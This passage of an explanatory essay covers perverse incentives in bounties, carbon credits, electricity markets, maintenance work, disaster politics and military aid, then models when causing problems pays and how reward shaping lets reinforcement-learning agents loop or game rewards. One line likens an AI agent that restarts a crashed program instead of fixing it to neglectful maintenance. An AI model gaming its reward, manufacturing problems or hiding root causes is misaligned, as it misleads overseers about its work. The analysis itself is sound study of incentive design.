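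The evidence does not show how much cheating there was. On Freakonomics, Vann described a health official coming upon one rat farm, but in the interview with Gilbert he described farms in several villages. Neither account includes an estimate of how many tails came from farmed rats. In the Freakonomics account, the hired catchers reached the daily counts before the public bounty began, although the version Vann gave Franceschini puts the bounty earlier. The peak of 20,114 is therefore not good evidence of cheating, though retellings often mention it alongside the rat farms.

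Debroy adds that Hanoi had more rats when the scheme ended than when it started. That is possible, but nobody had counted the live rats at either date. The city had a count of the kills it had paid for, but later learned that the count was unreliable.

Vann sees the episode as Vietnamese resistance to colonial rule. He told Saigoneer, in *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, that it was about supposedly powerless people outwitting powerful ones. Resentment may have made the cheating easier to justify and neighbours less likely to report it. But the money would have been a reason to cheat under any government, and the two motives are hard to separate without testimony from the farmers.

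After the scheme failed, the authorities relied on measures such as quarantining the sick and burning their belongings and often their homes. Vann says these worked better than the bounty, but they angered the people of Hanoi.

### Pigs that multiplied for another reason

A rising pest population does not prove that anyone is gaming a bounty. In 2007 Fort Benning, a US Army post in Georgia, offered hunters $40 for the tail of each wild pig they killed there. Robert Holtfreter, a doctoral student at Auburn University who was tracking the pigs with GPS and traps, had estimated that there were about 1,000. A year and a half later, hunters had claimed more than 1,000 kills, but Holtfreter's data showed that the population had grown.

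Some hunters were probably cheating. They had to hand in a form saying where each pig had died, and Holtfreter noticed one claim of about 30 pigs in two weeks on a sandy hill where the army drove tanks. A local meat processor told Freakonomics that people had phoned to ask for tails. Another processor said that a friend's pig farm had received similar requests, and that a piglet cost $5 or $10. Anyone who bought a piglet and handed in its tail could make at least $30. Most people the programme interviewed had heard such rumours, but none thought the cheating was widespread, and the post's conservation office had no record of any.

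The pig population grew mainly for reasons that involved no lawbreaking. A drought had just ended, so there was more food in the woods. The post also let hunters fill large buckets with cafeteria leftovers, including steaks and butter, to use as bait. A hunter might find 15 or 20 pigs at the bait and shoot three or four. The rest ate well, bred and learned to run from the sound of tyres on gravel. Hunters also preferred to shoot large males, whose loss hardly slows breeding. The bounty cost about $125,000 over three years, enough for some 3,100 tails.

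Fort Benning's bounty helped make its pig problem worse. The food that hunters put out as bait led to more pigs to shoot the next year, though as far as anyone knows the hunters did not intend this. Removing cheats from the scheme would have saved some money, but only ending the baiting would have slowed the growth of the pig population.

### Waste gas worth more than the product

A factory that makes a harmful by-product can increase its output openly because making the product is its normal business, whereas rat farmers have to hide what they are doing.

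HCFC-22 is a gas used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Making it also produces a waste gas, HFC-23, which warms the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. From 2005 a United Nations carbon-trading scheme gave factories credits for destroying HFC-23 instead of releasing it. The credits were proportional to the warming prevented, and factories could sell them to buyers who wanted to offset their own emissions.

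An example with invented round numbers shows why this was tempting. Suppose a factory produces 3 tonnes of waste gas for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant, each tonne of waste gas counts as 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a credit for one tonne of carbon dioxide sells for $10. Destroying the waste gas then earns 3 × 10,000 × $10, or $300,000, which is $3,000 for each tonne of refrigerant. If the refrigerant sells for $1,500 a tonne, the factory earns twice as much from the waste gas as from the product, and would have a reason to make refrigerant even if nobody wanted it.

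The factory could also run the process less carefully. Producing 4 tonnes of waste gas instead of 3 for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant would earn it another $100,000 without any increase in refrigerant sales. This would be harder to detect than making extra refrigerant, which shows up in the sales figures, because a badly tuned process can look like an ordinary technical fault.

Factories in the scheme made more refrigerant in order to have more waste to destroy, and the refrigerant's price fell considerably. Higher demand would normally have raised the price, so the fall suggests that producers had a new reason to sell, although cheaper manufacturing could have increased output and lowered the price too. The low price also gave refrigeration companies a reason to keep using a chemical that damages the ozone layer and warms the climate.

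When a factory makes extra waste and then destroys it, the harm comes from the credits it receives for doing so. In the example, a factory that creates and destroys one unnecessary tonne of HFC-23 receives credits for 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Whoever buys them can emit that much without any increase appearing in the accounts. The factory has prevented no emissions that would otherwise have happened, so the atmosphere ends up with 10,000 more tonnes of carbon dioxide than without the trade.

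The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013. That removed a major source of the profit from making extra waste, but it also reduced the payment for destroying waste that the factories would have made anyway. A less drastic rule would pay only up to a ceiling based on each factory's output and waste rate in the years before it knew about the scheme. If the ceiling used later years, the factory could raise its output before the scheme began to get a higher one. Governments can also require factories to destroy the gas, so that no payment depends on how much they make.

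### Selling power in order to buy it back

Electricity markets can create this incentive without anyone making a physical product. Many set one price for a large region, as if power could flow freely within it. When a line inside the region can't carry all the power generators have sold, the network operator pays to rearrange production. Generators can profit from these payments by making the congestion worse, which economists call increase-decrease gaming.

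Suppose the market price is 50 per megawatt-hour. The north of the region has more power stations than it needs, and the line to the south carries at most 1,000 megawatt-hours in an hour. Northern stations with costs of 30 or less sell 1,200. This is 200 more than the line can carry, so the operator asks northern stations to stand down.

A station that stops generating still owes its customers the power it sold, so it buys that power back from the operator. If generating would have cost the station 30 per megawatt-hour, it will pay up to 30. Suppose the price is 30, and the operator has to buy 200 megawatt-hours in the south, where the available stations charge 70. Relieving the line then costs the operator 200 × (70 − 30), or 8,000 for the hour.

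Suppose another northern station has costs of 60, so it would lose 10 on every unit it generated and sold at 50. If it expects the operator to ask it to stand down, it can sell at 50, buy back at 30 and keep 20 per unit without burning any fuel. When it does this with 300 megawatt-hours, stations in the south, which can hold out for the operator's higher price of 70, sell 300 less in the main market, so the price there stays at 50.

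The north has now sold 1,500 for a line that carries 1,000. The operator has to remove 500, and its bill rises to 500 × 40, or 20,000. The expensive station makes 300 × 20, or 6,000, and the southern stations make another 6,000 by selling 300 units at 70 instead of 50. These two gains account for the whole increase of 12,000. The same stations run by the same amounts as before, and consumers pay more for the same supply.

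Every trade is real and nobody has to lie. The expensive station's sale worsens the planned overload, and the line could fail if the operator did nothing. In that sense the station causes a real problem, though the operator solves it before the line is overloaded.

The trick is risky because if the line turns out to have room, the station must generate at a cost of 60 for a price of 50 and loses 10 per unit. Since it gains 20 when the operator calls, the sale is profitable on average if the chance of a call is above one in three. A generator in a place with rare, unpredictable congestion would do better to be honest, but one behind a line that overloads every windy afternoon could make the sale routinely, which would make overloads even more frequent.

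The operator could require each station that stands down to hand back what it saved on fuel. The station with costs of 60 would then receive 50 and pay back 60, losing 10. A station with costs of 30 would keep 20, the same as it would have earned by generating. But the operator would have to know each station's costs, and the expensive station could still make 20 by claiming that its costs were 30. A more thorough change would be to set different prices on either side of the line. With too much power in the north, the price there would fall to 30, so the expensive station could no longer sell at 50 and then profit by standing down.

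### Who could cheat, and who noticed

| Scheme | Who could add to the problem | What earned the money | What gave cheating away, or could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes in Madras, 1872–73 | Anyone able to hatch or rear snakes | A dead venomous snake | Nothing beyond rumour |
| Rats in Hanoi, 1902 | Any resident with a cage | A tail | Live rats without tails, and rat farms |
| Pigs at Fort Benning, from 2007 | Hunters, by putting out food | A tail | Kills in implausible places |
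| HFC-23 credits, from 2005 | The factories that made the gas | Gas destroyed | Rising refrigerant output and a falling price |
| Electricity congestion (worked example) | Stations behind an overloaded line | A cut in planned output | Stations offering power below cost |

All five schemes paid for removal, and the payers mostly recorded removals. Fort Benning was an exception because someone there also estimated how many pigs were left, so it learned within 18 months that the bounty was failing, whether or not the tails were genuine. Officials in Hanoi had to come across the evidence themselves. A monthly survey of a few sewers would have shown whether the rats were declining, without anyone having to find a rat farm.

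The type of proof also matters. A rat's tail is light, easy to count and easy to remove from a living rat. Requiring whole carcasses would have stopped people from collecting bounties on rats they left alive, but not from farming rats, because inspecting a carcass could not have shown where the rat came from. Similarly, an inspector could confirm that a factory had destroyed every tonne of waste gas it claimed without detecting that it had made some of the gas for the credits. Detecting this requires estimating what the factory would have produced without the payment, which is only possible by comparison with other periods or other factories.

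### A bounty that drew no known breeders

If the rumours were false, Madras ran a very large bounty without the cheating that made bounties notorious. The payments brought in more than 1.25 million snakes in a year, so they did get snakes killed. It is less clear whether they saved lives, because the number of snakes killed does not measure deaths from snakebite. Catchers may also have concentrated on scrubland, where snakes were easiest to find, and left alone those near houses.

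Tiger bounties were a stronger temptation to cheat. In some provinces the reward for a tiger reached 500 rupees, about 4,000 days' pay at the Bengal wage of two annas. Yet the Society found no allegation that anybody bred tigers, or wolves, for the money. A tiger takes years to raise, eats a great deal of meat and is hard to hide from the neighbours. The size of the reward matters less than how hard the pest is to produce compared with how hard it is to find. Tigers are so much harder to breed than rats that even a reward this large seems not to have led anyone to breed them.

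In 1874 a strict proof rule in Bengal's Howrah district mostly deterred honest snake catchers. Bengal offered two annas a cobra, and people in Howrah had to bring the snake alive to a government station, a journey of several hours. A newspaper called the experiment an "almost complete failure". Most divisions reported no cobras, partly because the trial ran outside the snake season and partly because a day of dangerous, uncertain work paid no more than a day of ordinary labour. The rule would have prevented faked kills, but it would not have stopped breeders, who had live snakes to hand.

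Catchers take the easiest animals first, so the remaining wild ones take more effort to catch, while breeding one takes the same effort as before. A successful bounty therefore becomes more tempting to cheat as it nears its goal, especially if the authorities raise the reward to keep catchers interested. The Week reports that in Hanoi the payment for dead rats rose from one cent to two in 1902 and to four in 1904. Madras halved its reward to save money while snakes were still arriving in huge numbers, and the cut also made breeding cobras less profitable.

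## Letting problems happen when only rescue is rewarded

Farming rats for a bounty takes cages, food and some secrecy, but neglect takes no action. A heating engineer who ignores a worn seal need not be there when the pump fails, and a worn seal in an old boiler is not suspicious in itself. Inspection notes might show that the engineer knew about the wear, but an engineer who never opens the casing has no notes and no knowledge of the wear to hide.

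Unlike sabotage, neglect can happen in good faith. An engineer may honestly think that a seal will last another winter, or that three broken boilers matter more today than a pump that still runs. Often the engineer is right, because nobody can replace every part early. The fee for breakdowns only has to sway close decisions, and the engineer may never notice that it does. Someone who would refuse to sabotage a boiler could therefore neglect boilers for years without feeling guilty. That probably makes neglect much more common than sabotage, but also harder to count.

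### When only one task can earn a bonus

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explained why paying for results can make this worse. Earlier models mostly dealt with how strongly to reward a worker for a single task. Theirs lets the worker divide attention between several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. In the basic case, how tiring the work is depends only on total attention, *t*₁ + *t*₂, and not on which task it goes to. People will also do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, and they don't mind how they divide that time between tasks.

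Suppose the employer pays *α*₁ for each unit of attention to the first task and *α*₂ for the second. The worker will do both only if *α*₁ = *α*₂, because otherwise they will spend all their time on the better-paid one. If the employer cannot measure the second task, *α*₂ is zero. An employer who wants both tasks done must then set *α*₁ to zero too and pay a fixed wage.

A small example shows how a bonus can reduce the value of a technician's work. The technician will work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage at a plant that always has more broken machines than one person can mend. An hour of repairs is worth 100 to the plant. An hour of preventive maintenance is worth 300 for the first ten hours a week and nothing after that. Under the fixed wage, the manager asks for ten hours of maintenance and 30 of repairs, which are worth 3,000 + 3,000 = 6,000 a week.

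The manager can count repairs but can't tell careful maintenance from idling. If repairs now earn a bonus of 30 an hour, the technician gives up 30 for each hour spent on maintenance instead. The technician stops doing maintenance and perhaps works five hours longer for the extra money. The plant gets 45 hours of repairs, worth 4,500, and pays 1,350 in bonuses, which leaves it worse off than before even though the technician is working harder.

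In this example, prevention and repair compete only for time. In a plant without a backlog, prevention also leaves fewer repairs to do. If an hour of maintenance prevents a two-hour repair, the technician loses 60 in bonus, even if there was nothing else to do in that hour.

The result depends on the tasks being substitutes. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if doing more of the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, there is a stronger case for rewarding the measured task. For example, a technician who repairs many pumps may learn which seals wear out first. They also suggest splitting the work, so that one person does the measurable tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest. That would protect the time for maintenance, but the person doing the repairs would still gain from every breakdown.

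### Firms that promote their rescuers

Repenning and Sterman (2001) describe the same conflict in real companies in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. The title is a remark by an engineer at a car company. They drew on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to ask why programmes for improving factories and product development so often fail.

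In their explanation, a supervisor who skips scheduled maintenance gets more output at once because the machines keep running, and the breakdowns come later. An AI agent that restarts a crashed program instead of fixing the fault takes the same kind of shortcut. As breakdowns accumulate, repairs take up time that might have gone into maintenance, which causes more breakdowns. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

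Managers can easily misread the effect of pressure on their staff. Suppose a manager needs the equivalent of six more hours of work per person each week and pressures the staff to provide it. They find two hours by taking shorter breaks and four by dropping training and maintenance. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output, three times the actual increase in working time, and concludes that the staff had been slacking. When the lack of training and maintenance reduces output months later, the manager is likely to blame laziness again.

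A firm that depends on last-minute rescues promotes the people who carry them out, and those people tend to favor others like themselves. In these cases, this could happen without anyone wanting a crisis. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman that he or she had advanced by delivering troubled projects.

The trap was expensive for the chemical company Du Pont. In 1991 it found that it was spending 10 to 30 percent more on maintenance, per dollar of plant value, than the leading firms, while its plants ran 10 to 15 percent less of the time. A team then built a training game in which staff ran a simulated plant and saw planned maintenance raise costs before it lowered them. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent at plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, and rose by 7 percent at 23 comparable plants that did not. Participation was voluntary, and the plants that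 took part may have had keener managers, so some of the difference could have appeared without the programme.

British Petroleum's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the game in 1994, and its maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months. The average time between pump failures eventually increased from 12 months to 58. The threat of closure in 1996 may have contributed, since the workers who stayed had a strong reason to make the refinery worth buying. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. The team's members had known about the waste and how to stop it for eight years.

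Nobody received a bonus for burning butane, and the staff believed that they had no time to fix the problem and that it was beyond their control. The case studies are therefore better evidence that overworked organisations neglect prevention than that rewards for rescue cause the neglect. Repenning and Sterman also do not compare firms that promote rescuers with similar firms that don't.

### Voters who pay for relief

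Politicians may face a similar incentive when they spend money on natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in US counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control, and counted the money spent in the three years before each election. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings, to test whether the president's party did unusually well in a county when that county received unusually large sums.

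Disaster relief won votes for the president's party, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points there. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1 percent rise in relief nationwide, about $122 million over four years, would win some 4,500 votes, or roughly $27,000 per vote. Only money paid directly to individuals produced the gain. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

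Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of the neglected spending. Raising preparedness spending by 1 percent over two election cycles cut damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so an increase that cost $6.7 million saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Adding the savings in later cycles, after allowing 4 percent a year for interest and 6 percent for wear, brings the total to about $15 per dollar.

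The standard error on the 0.105 implies a 95 percent range of roughly $3 to $27 around the $15 estimate, not counting uncertainty about the interest rate or the rate of wear. The $15 is also an average, and the next project on the list would probably save less than the best ones already built. *Ancestry Diversity and Investment in Hazard Mitigation* (2021) reports that studies of US federal programmes found savings of $1.15 to $7 per dollar, and cites a $261 million system of dunes that saved the government only $46 million after Hurricane Sandy. Preparedness seems to have saved more than it cost on average, but not in every case.

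Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute this, arguing that votes show what people rewarded, not what they wanted. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent chose prevention as the priority and 20 percent chose relief. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

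Survey answers don't commit people to anything, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at 11 state referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures had put to voters. Nine of them (82 percent) passed, compared with 75 percent of such referendums on all subjects. At that typical rate, about eight of the 11 would have passed, so prevention is at least not unusually unpopular.

The two studies are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. Respondents in the survey knew what each governor had spent, whereas few voters learn that a levee held. Healy and Malhotra report a case in which the government made prevention more visible. In the late 1990s FEMA, the federal disaster agency, gave 57 communities grants for a publicised local programme called Project Impact. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 points better in those counties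 than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra caution that other differences between the counties could explain this.

Gailmard and Patty's *Preventing Prevention* (2019) offers an explanation in which voters are fully rational but don't know politicians' motives. In its mathematical model, these voters re-elect incumbents who spend too little on prevention and would punish any who spent more. Gilens and colleagues take the underlying worry to be corrupt or wasteful spending, which their respondents did not consider a strong reason to prefer relief. Publicity should help if ignorance is the main obstacle, but it would do much less to overcome distrust.

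A president wins more votes by sending cheques after a flood than by preventing one. This gives presidents a reason to neglect prevention, but little reason to want disasters. The federal government delivered more than $94.8 billion in relief after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, but the president's party still lost heavily in the 2006 and 2008 elections, perhaps because voters remembered the mishandled first response.

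### Governments paid to fight militants

Military aid can give a government a more direct interest in a continuing threat. The United States gave about $470 billion in foreign military aid between 1968 and 2014, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank. Some of it went to governments with terrorist groups on their territory. *Transnational terrorism, US military aid, and the incentive to misrepresent* (Bapat, 2011) uses a game-theoretic model to show that a government has little reason to end a terrorist campaign quickly if it receives aid only while the campaign continues.

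*US Foreign Aid, Interstate Rivalry, and Incentives for Counterterrorism Cooperation* (Boutton 2014) tests a version of this idea with data on aid and attacks. US aid was associated with less terrorism in countries without a rival state and more terrorism in countries with at least one. Boutton argues that a government that fears a rival state wants the aid for that contest, so it has a reason to keep the terrorist threat going. *Of terrorism and revenue* (Boutton 2019) extends the argument to personalist regimes, in which one ruler holds power by paying off supporters and domestic rivals.

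Yemen is the most vivid example in Boutton's essay *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket* (2015). US aid surged after al-Qaeda bombed the warship USS Cole there in 2000, and fell in 2005. A series of mysterious prison escapes and amnesty deals then helped al-Qaeda's local branch to revive. Boutton interprets the escapes and deals as partly a way of winning the aid back. After the group's failed attempts to bomb American airliners in 2009 and 2010, a Yemeni official called the planned attacks "a blessing for us". The remark shows that the government benefited, but not that it planned to. If officials did let prisoners escape to attract aid, they went beyond neglect and helped to cause the problem.

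The essay reports that attacks on Americans strongly predict US aid, so aid and terrorism could rise together even if aid had no effect on terrorism. Comparing countries with and without rivals helps, because aid should follow attacks in both groups. But a rival state may also arm militants across the border, which would raise both the violence and the need for aid. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026) notes that governments receiving more conditional military aid tend to cooperate less on security, and proposes a different explanation that treats the aid as insurance. The same correlation would appear if donors had to offer more to reluctant governments.

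Aid does not always have this effect. The United States helped Indonesia create an elite counterterrorism force after the Bali bombing of 2002, and Boutton credits Indonesia's democratic government with nearly eliminating the threat of international terrorism in the country. In Kenya, attacks scare off tourists and hurt the president's popularity. A government that loses more from violence than it gains in aid has reason to end the violence, even if the aid would then stop.

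### Do institutions preserve their problems?

The writer Clay Shirky has made a much broader claim, that institutions will try to preserve the problem to which they are the solution. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, named this the Shirky principle in 2010. This can happen without a conspiracy, since staff who have spent their careers managing a problem may sincerely doubt a proposal to end it, particularly if it would make their skills worthless.

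The principle is hard to test by looking at existing institutions. An institution that solves its problem often closes or finds other work, so most of those still working on their original problem have not solved it. This would be true even if no institution had ever preserved a problem on purpose. Some problems also persist just because they are difficult, as fires do despite the work of fire brigades. A better test would follow Boutton's approach and check whether institutions that depend on a problem do worse at ending it than similar institutions that don't depend on it.

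The eradication of smallpox is the best-known counterexample to the claim that institutions always preserve the problems they work on. The World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against the disease in 1967, the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Conditions were unusually favorable because the virus had no animal host, a good vaccine existed, and governments would save the cost of routine vaccination once the disease was gone. The WHO also had plenty of other diseases to work on, so its survival never depended on smallpox. The case is therefore weaker evidence about institutions that work on only one problem.

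The March of Dimes, an American charity that raised money to fight polio, had more to lose by succeeding. It funded the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine, which came into use in 1955, and in 1958 it turned to birth defects.

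## When causing a problem pays, with a worked model

An agent loses nothing through neglect, but causing a problem takes effort and risks punishment, so the agent gains from causing one only if the reward for fixing it is large enough. A small model can be used to calculate how large that reward must be.

### Two states and one choice

Suppose a boiler is in one of two states, "fine" or "problem", and time passes in equal steps. When there is a problem, the agent fixes it and earns *R*, and the boiler is fine again at the next step. When the boiler is fine, the agent can wait or cause a problem. If the agent waits, a problem arises by itself with probability *p* before the next step. If the agent causes one, a problem is certain at the next step, and the agent loses *k* in reward.

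The cost *k* is the effort plus the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If loosening a fitting takes effort worth 0.2 and carries a 2 percent chance of a penalty of 40, then *k* is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. The reward *R* is what the agent has left after paying for parts and labour, so a fee that only covers the work makes *R* zero and removes the incentive. Praise and enjoyment also count towards *R*.

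Each step of delay multiplies a reward's present value by a factor *g*. With *g* = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 now if it comes in one step and 8.1 if it comes in two. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the value of a way of behaving as the expected total of all future rewards, discounted in this way.

Let *W* be the value of always waiting, starting from a fine boiler. A boiler with a problem is worth *R* + *gW* to the same agent, who earns *R* at once and has a fine boiler one step later. Therefore

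*W* = *g*[(1 − *p*)*W* + *p*(*R* + *gW*)]

Collecting the terms in *W* gives *W*(1 − *g*)(1 + *gp*) = *gpR*, so

*W* = *gpR* / ((1 − *g*)(1 + *gp*))

Let *C* be the value of causing a problem whenever the boiler is fine. The agent pays *k* now, earns *R* one step later, and is back at the start one step after that. So *C* = −*k* + *g*(*R* + *gC*), which gives

*C* = (*gR* − *k*) / (1 − *g*²)

Causing pays when *C* is greater than *W*, and that condition simplifies to

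*k* < *gR*(1 − *p*) / (1 + *gp*)

The right-hand side is the gain from one act of sabotage, before subtracting its cost. Sabotage raises the chance of a problem at the next step from *p* to 1, an increase of 1 − *p*. Having a problem to fix is worth *R* / (1 + *gp*) more than having none, which is slightly less than *R* because no new problem can begin during the repair step. The factor *g* is there because the fee comes one step after the cost. The comparison is the same every time the boiler is fine, so if sabotage pays at one of those steps, it pays at all of them.

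With *R* = 10, *g* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.05, the threshold is about 8.2. If *k* is 1, waiting is worth about 4.3 and causing a problem is worth about 42. An agent who cared only about this reward would cause a problem at every opportunity.

More patient agents have higher thresholds. The threshold is about 4.6 at *g* = 0.5 and about 9 at *g* = 0.99. At *g* = 0 it is zero, because the agent counts the cost but not the later fee. Similarly, a system in training gains nothing by causing a problem on the last step of an episode, because it has no time left to earn the reward for fixing it.

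The same model covers neglect. If the agent could prevent every natural problem at no cost by tightening a valve at each step, doing so would earn nothing, while leaving the valve alone would be worth 4.3. Neglect therefore earns more than prevention for any positive *R*, whereas sabotage is worthwhile only below a certain cost.

### Why rare problems are the most tempting

The threshold falls as natural problems become more common. At *p* = 0.5 it is about 3.1, so sabotage that costs 5 would be worthwhile for the agent at *p* = 0.05 but not at *p* = 0.5. In the table below, *R* is 10, *g* is 0.9 and *k* is 1.

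| Chance of a natural problem per step | Value of waiting | Value of causing | Highest *k* at which causing pays | Fixes per 100 steps if the agent waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 42.1 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 4.3 | 42.1 | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.2 | 15.3 | 42.1 | 6.1 | 16.7 |
| 0.5 | 31.0 | 42.1 | 3.1 | 33.3 |
| 0.9 | 44.8 | 42.1 | 0.5 | 47.4 |

Causing problems is worth the same in every row, because an agent who always causes the next problem never waits for a natural one. Only the value of waiting changes. When problems come by themselves nine times out of ten, causing them adds little, and a cost of 1 is enough to deter it. When they hardly ever come, almost all of the agent's reward depends on causing them. A volunteer at a quiet fire station therefore has more to gain from lighting a fire than one who is called out every night.

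Deterring sabotage also takes a larger penalty when problems are rarer. If sabotage takes effort worth 0.2 and has a 2 percent chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed about 145 when *p* is 0.5 and about 400, or 40 fees, when *p* is 0.05.

Employers can strengthen the incentive to cause problems by trying to pay fairly. Suppose the chance of a natural problem falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and the employer wants an honest agent to still earn 4.3 in total. The fee must then rise from 10 to about 48, which raises the threshold from 8.2 to about 43. Paying per call-out is therefore a dangerous way to keep someone on standby for very rare emergencies.

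Sabotage is also easier to notice when problems are naturally rare, provided someone counts them. An agent who always causes problems fixes 50 in every 100 steps, which is about ten times the natural number when *p* is 0.05 but only one and a half times when *p* is 0.5. Even when *p* is 0.05, though, a single extra problem would raise the count only from about five to about six, which could easily happen by chance, and would still bring a gain of about 7 after the cost of 1. A careful saboteur would therefore cause only a few problems. The formula doesn't capture this because it holds *k* constant, whereas in practice the risk of being caught grows with each unexplained problem.

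### Charging for the problem as well as paying for the fix

A payer can cancel the gain from sabotage without finding out who caused each problem. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where designers often use reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide a system that would otherwise earn a reward only for finishing a long task. Reward shaping can go wrong in much the same way as payment per fix.

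Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the difficulty with a simulated bicycle on a short road. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and by repeating this it can collect more than 100. Klassen quotes a similar experiment from 1998, in which the designers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards its goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

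Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which can be any measure of how good the state is. Moving from state *s* to state *s′* then earns an extra

*F* = *g*Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

The theorem is that adding *F* does not change which behaviours are optimal.

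The proof works because the intermediate terms cancel. The first move adds *g*Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀). The second adds *g*Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁), which is worth *g*²Φ(*s*₂) − *g*Φ(*s*₁) at the start, so the two terms in Φ(*s*₁) cancel. Every later state drops out in the same way, leaving only −Φ(*s*₀) and a final term that shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows. The agent cannot change the state it started in, so the extra rewards add the same amount to the total whatever it does. It follows that no cycle of states brings a net benefit from the shaping, as Wiewiora (2003) notes in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*.

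The boiler has only two states, "fine" and "problem". If the potential of "fine" is 0 and the potential of "problem" is −*R*, or −10, the extra rewards are as follows.

- When a problem appears, the agent receives 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9.
- When the agent fixes it, the agent receives 0.9 × 0 − (−10) = 10.

The reward of 10 comes one step after the penalty of 9, so it is worth 9 when the problem appears and the two cancel. An agent that causes problems still loses *k* each time, so always causing them is worth −*k* / (1 − *g*²), or about −5.3 when *k* is 1, while waiting is worth 0. The chance of a natural problem no longer affects the comparison, so the agent has no more reason to cause rare problems than common ones.

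An honest agent also earns nothing overall, so the payer has to add a wage. A fixed wage at every step, whatever the state, does not change which choice is better.

Because the charge applies to every problem, including natural ones, the payer does not need to investigate what caused each one, but the scheme can seem unfair.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of extra reward may change the best behaviour unless the designer knows something more about the environment. This means that no other form is safe in every environment, not that every other form does harm, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A plain fee of 10 per fix is safe for the boiler if sabotage costs more than 8.2, and it was safe for the simulated vacuum cleaner that had no way to drop dirt. It becomes unsafe when the agent finds a cheaper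 way to cause the problem. Many reward functions lack the guarantee that comes with the potential-based form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which tests rewards written by a language model, notes that nothing forces such rewards into that form.

### Where the cancellation falls short

The cancellation removes the reason to cause problems but gives the agent no reason to fix them. If the agent leaves a problem alone, the formula gives a reward of 0.9 × (−10) − (−10) = 1 at every step, starting one step after the penalty. Discounted to the time the problem appears, these rewards total 9, the same as the reward for fixing it promptly, so either choice offsets the penalty of 9. The reason to fix problems has to come from the original reward, which the extra rewards leave unchanged.

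A payer could withhold that payment of 1. The agent would then lose 9 when a problem appeared, gain 10 on fixing it and receive nothing in between. Delay would therefore cost the agent money, and sabotage would still earn nothing. This is the same as keeping the strict formula and fining the agent 1 for every step on which it leaves a problem open.

The theorem is also about the best behaviour, not how a system learns. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained simulated agents to cross a nine-by-nine grid through a single gap in a wall or a line of lava. In one version, the agents earned a bonus for each step that brought them nearer to the goal and lost nothing for stepping back. The agent failed to learn the task in all 20 runs, and in almost every test episode it went round in a loop. With the same measure of distance in the potential-based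 form, which subtracts reward for stepping back, the agent failed to learn in only three of 20 runs.

The correct form also had side effects. In a task that ends, the potential must be zero in every final state, or the cancellation fails. An agent halfway across the grid had a potential of about −0.5, so dying in the lava raised its potential to zero and earned it an extra reward of about 0.5. The best step towards the goal earned only about 0.12. Dying gained the agent nothing over the whole episode, because it would have received the same total by reaching the goal. But early in training the agents had not yet learned that. During the first 500,000 steps, 53 percent of episodes ended in the lava, compared with 23 percent without the extra rewards.

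In another version, which measured distance along the shortest open path and let the agents see less of the grid, the agents looped until time ran out in three of ten runs. They collected more undiscounted reward in those episodes than in ones where they reached the goal. This resembles the reward of 1 for leaving the boiler broken, which a learner may favor if it does not discount correctly. But when Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potentials to penalize agents for not moving, two of ten runs still failed, and the researchers do not know why.

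Wiewiora's main result explains how a reward that cancels out can still affect learning. For simple learners that keep a table of how good each action seems, adding potential-based rewards has the same effect as starting the table with the potentials already in it. In the boiler example, the starting values would be 10 lower when there is a problem than when there isn't. Good starting values speed up learning and bad ones slow it down, but neither changes which behaviour is best.

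### Paying for the condition instead

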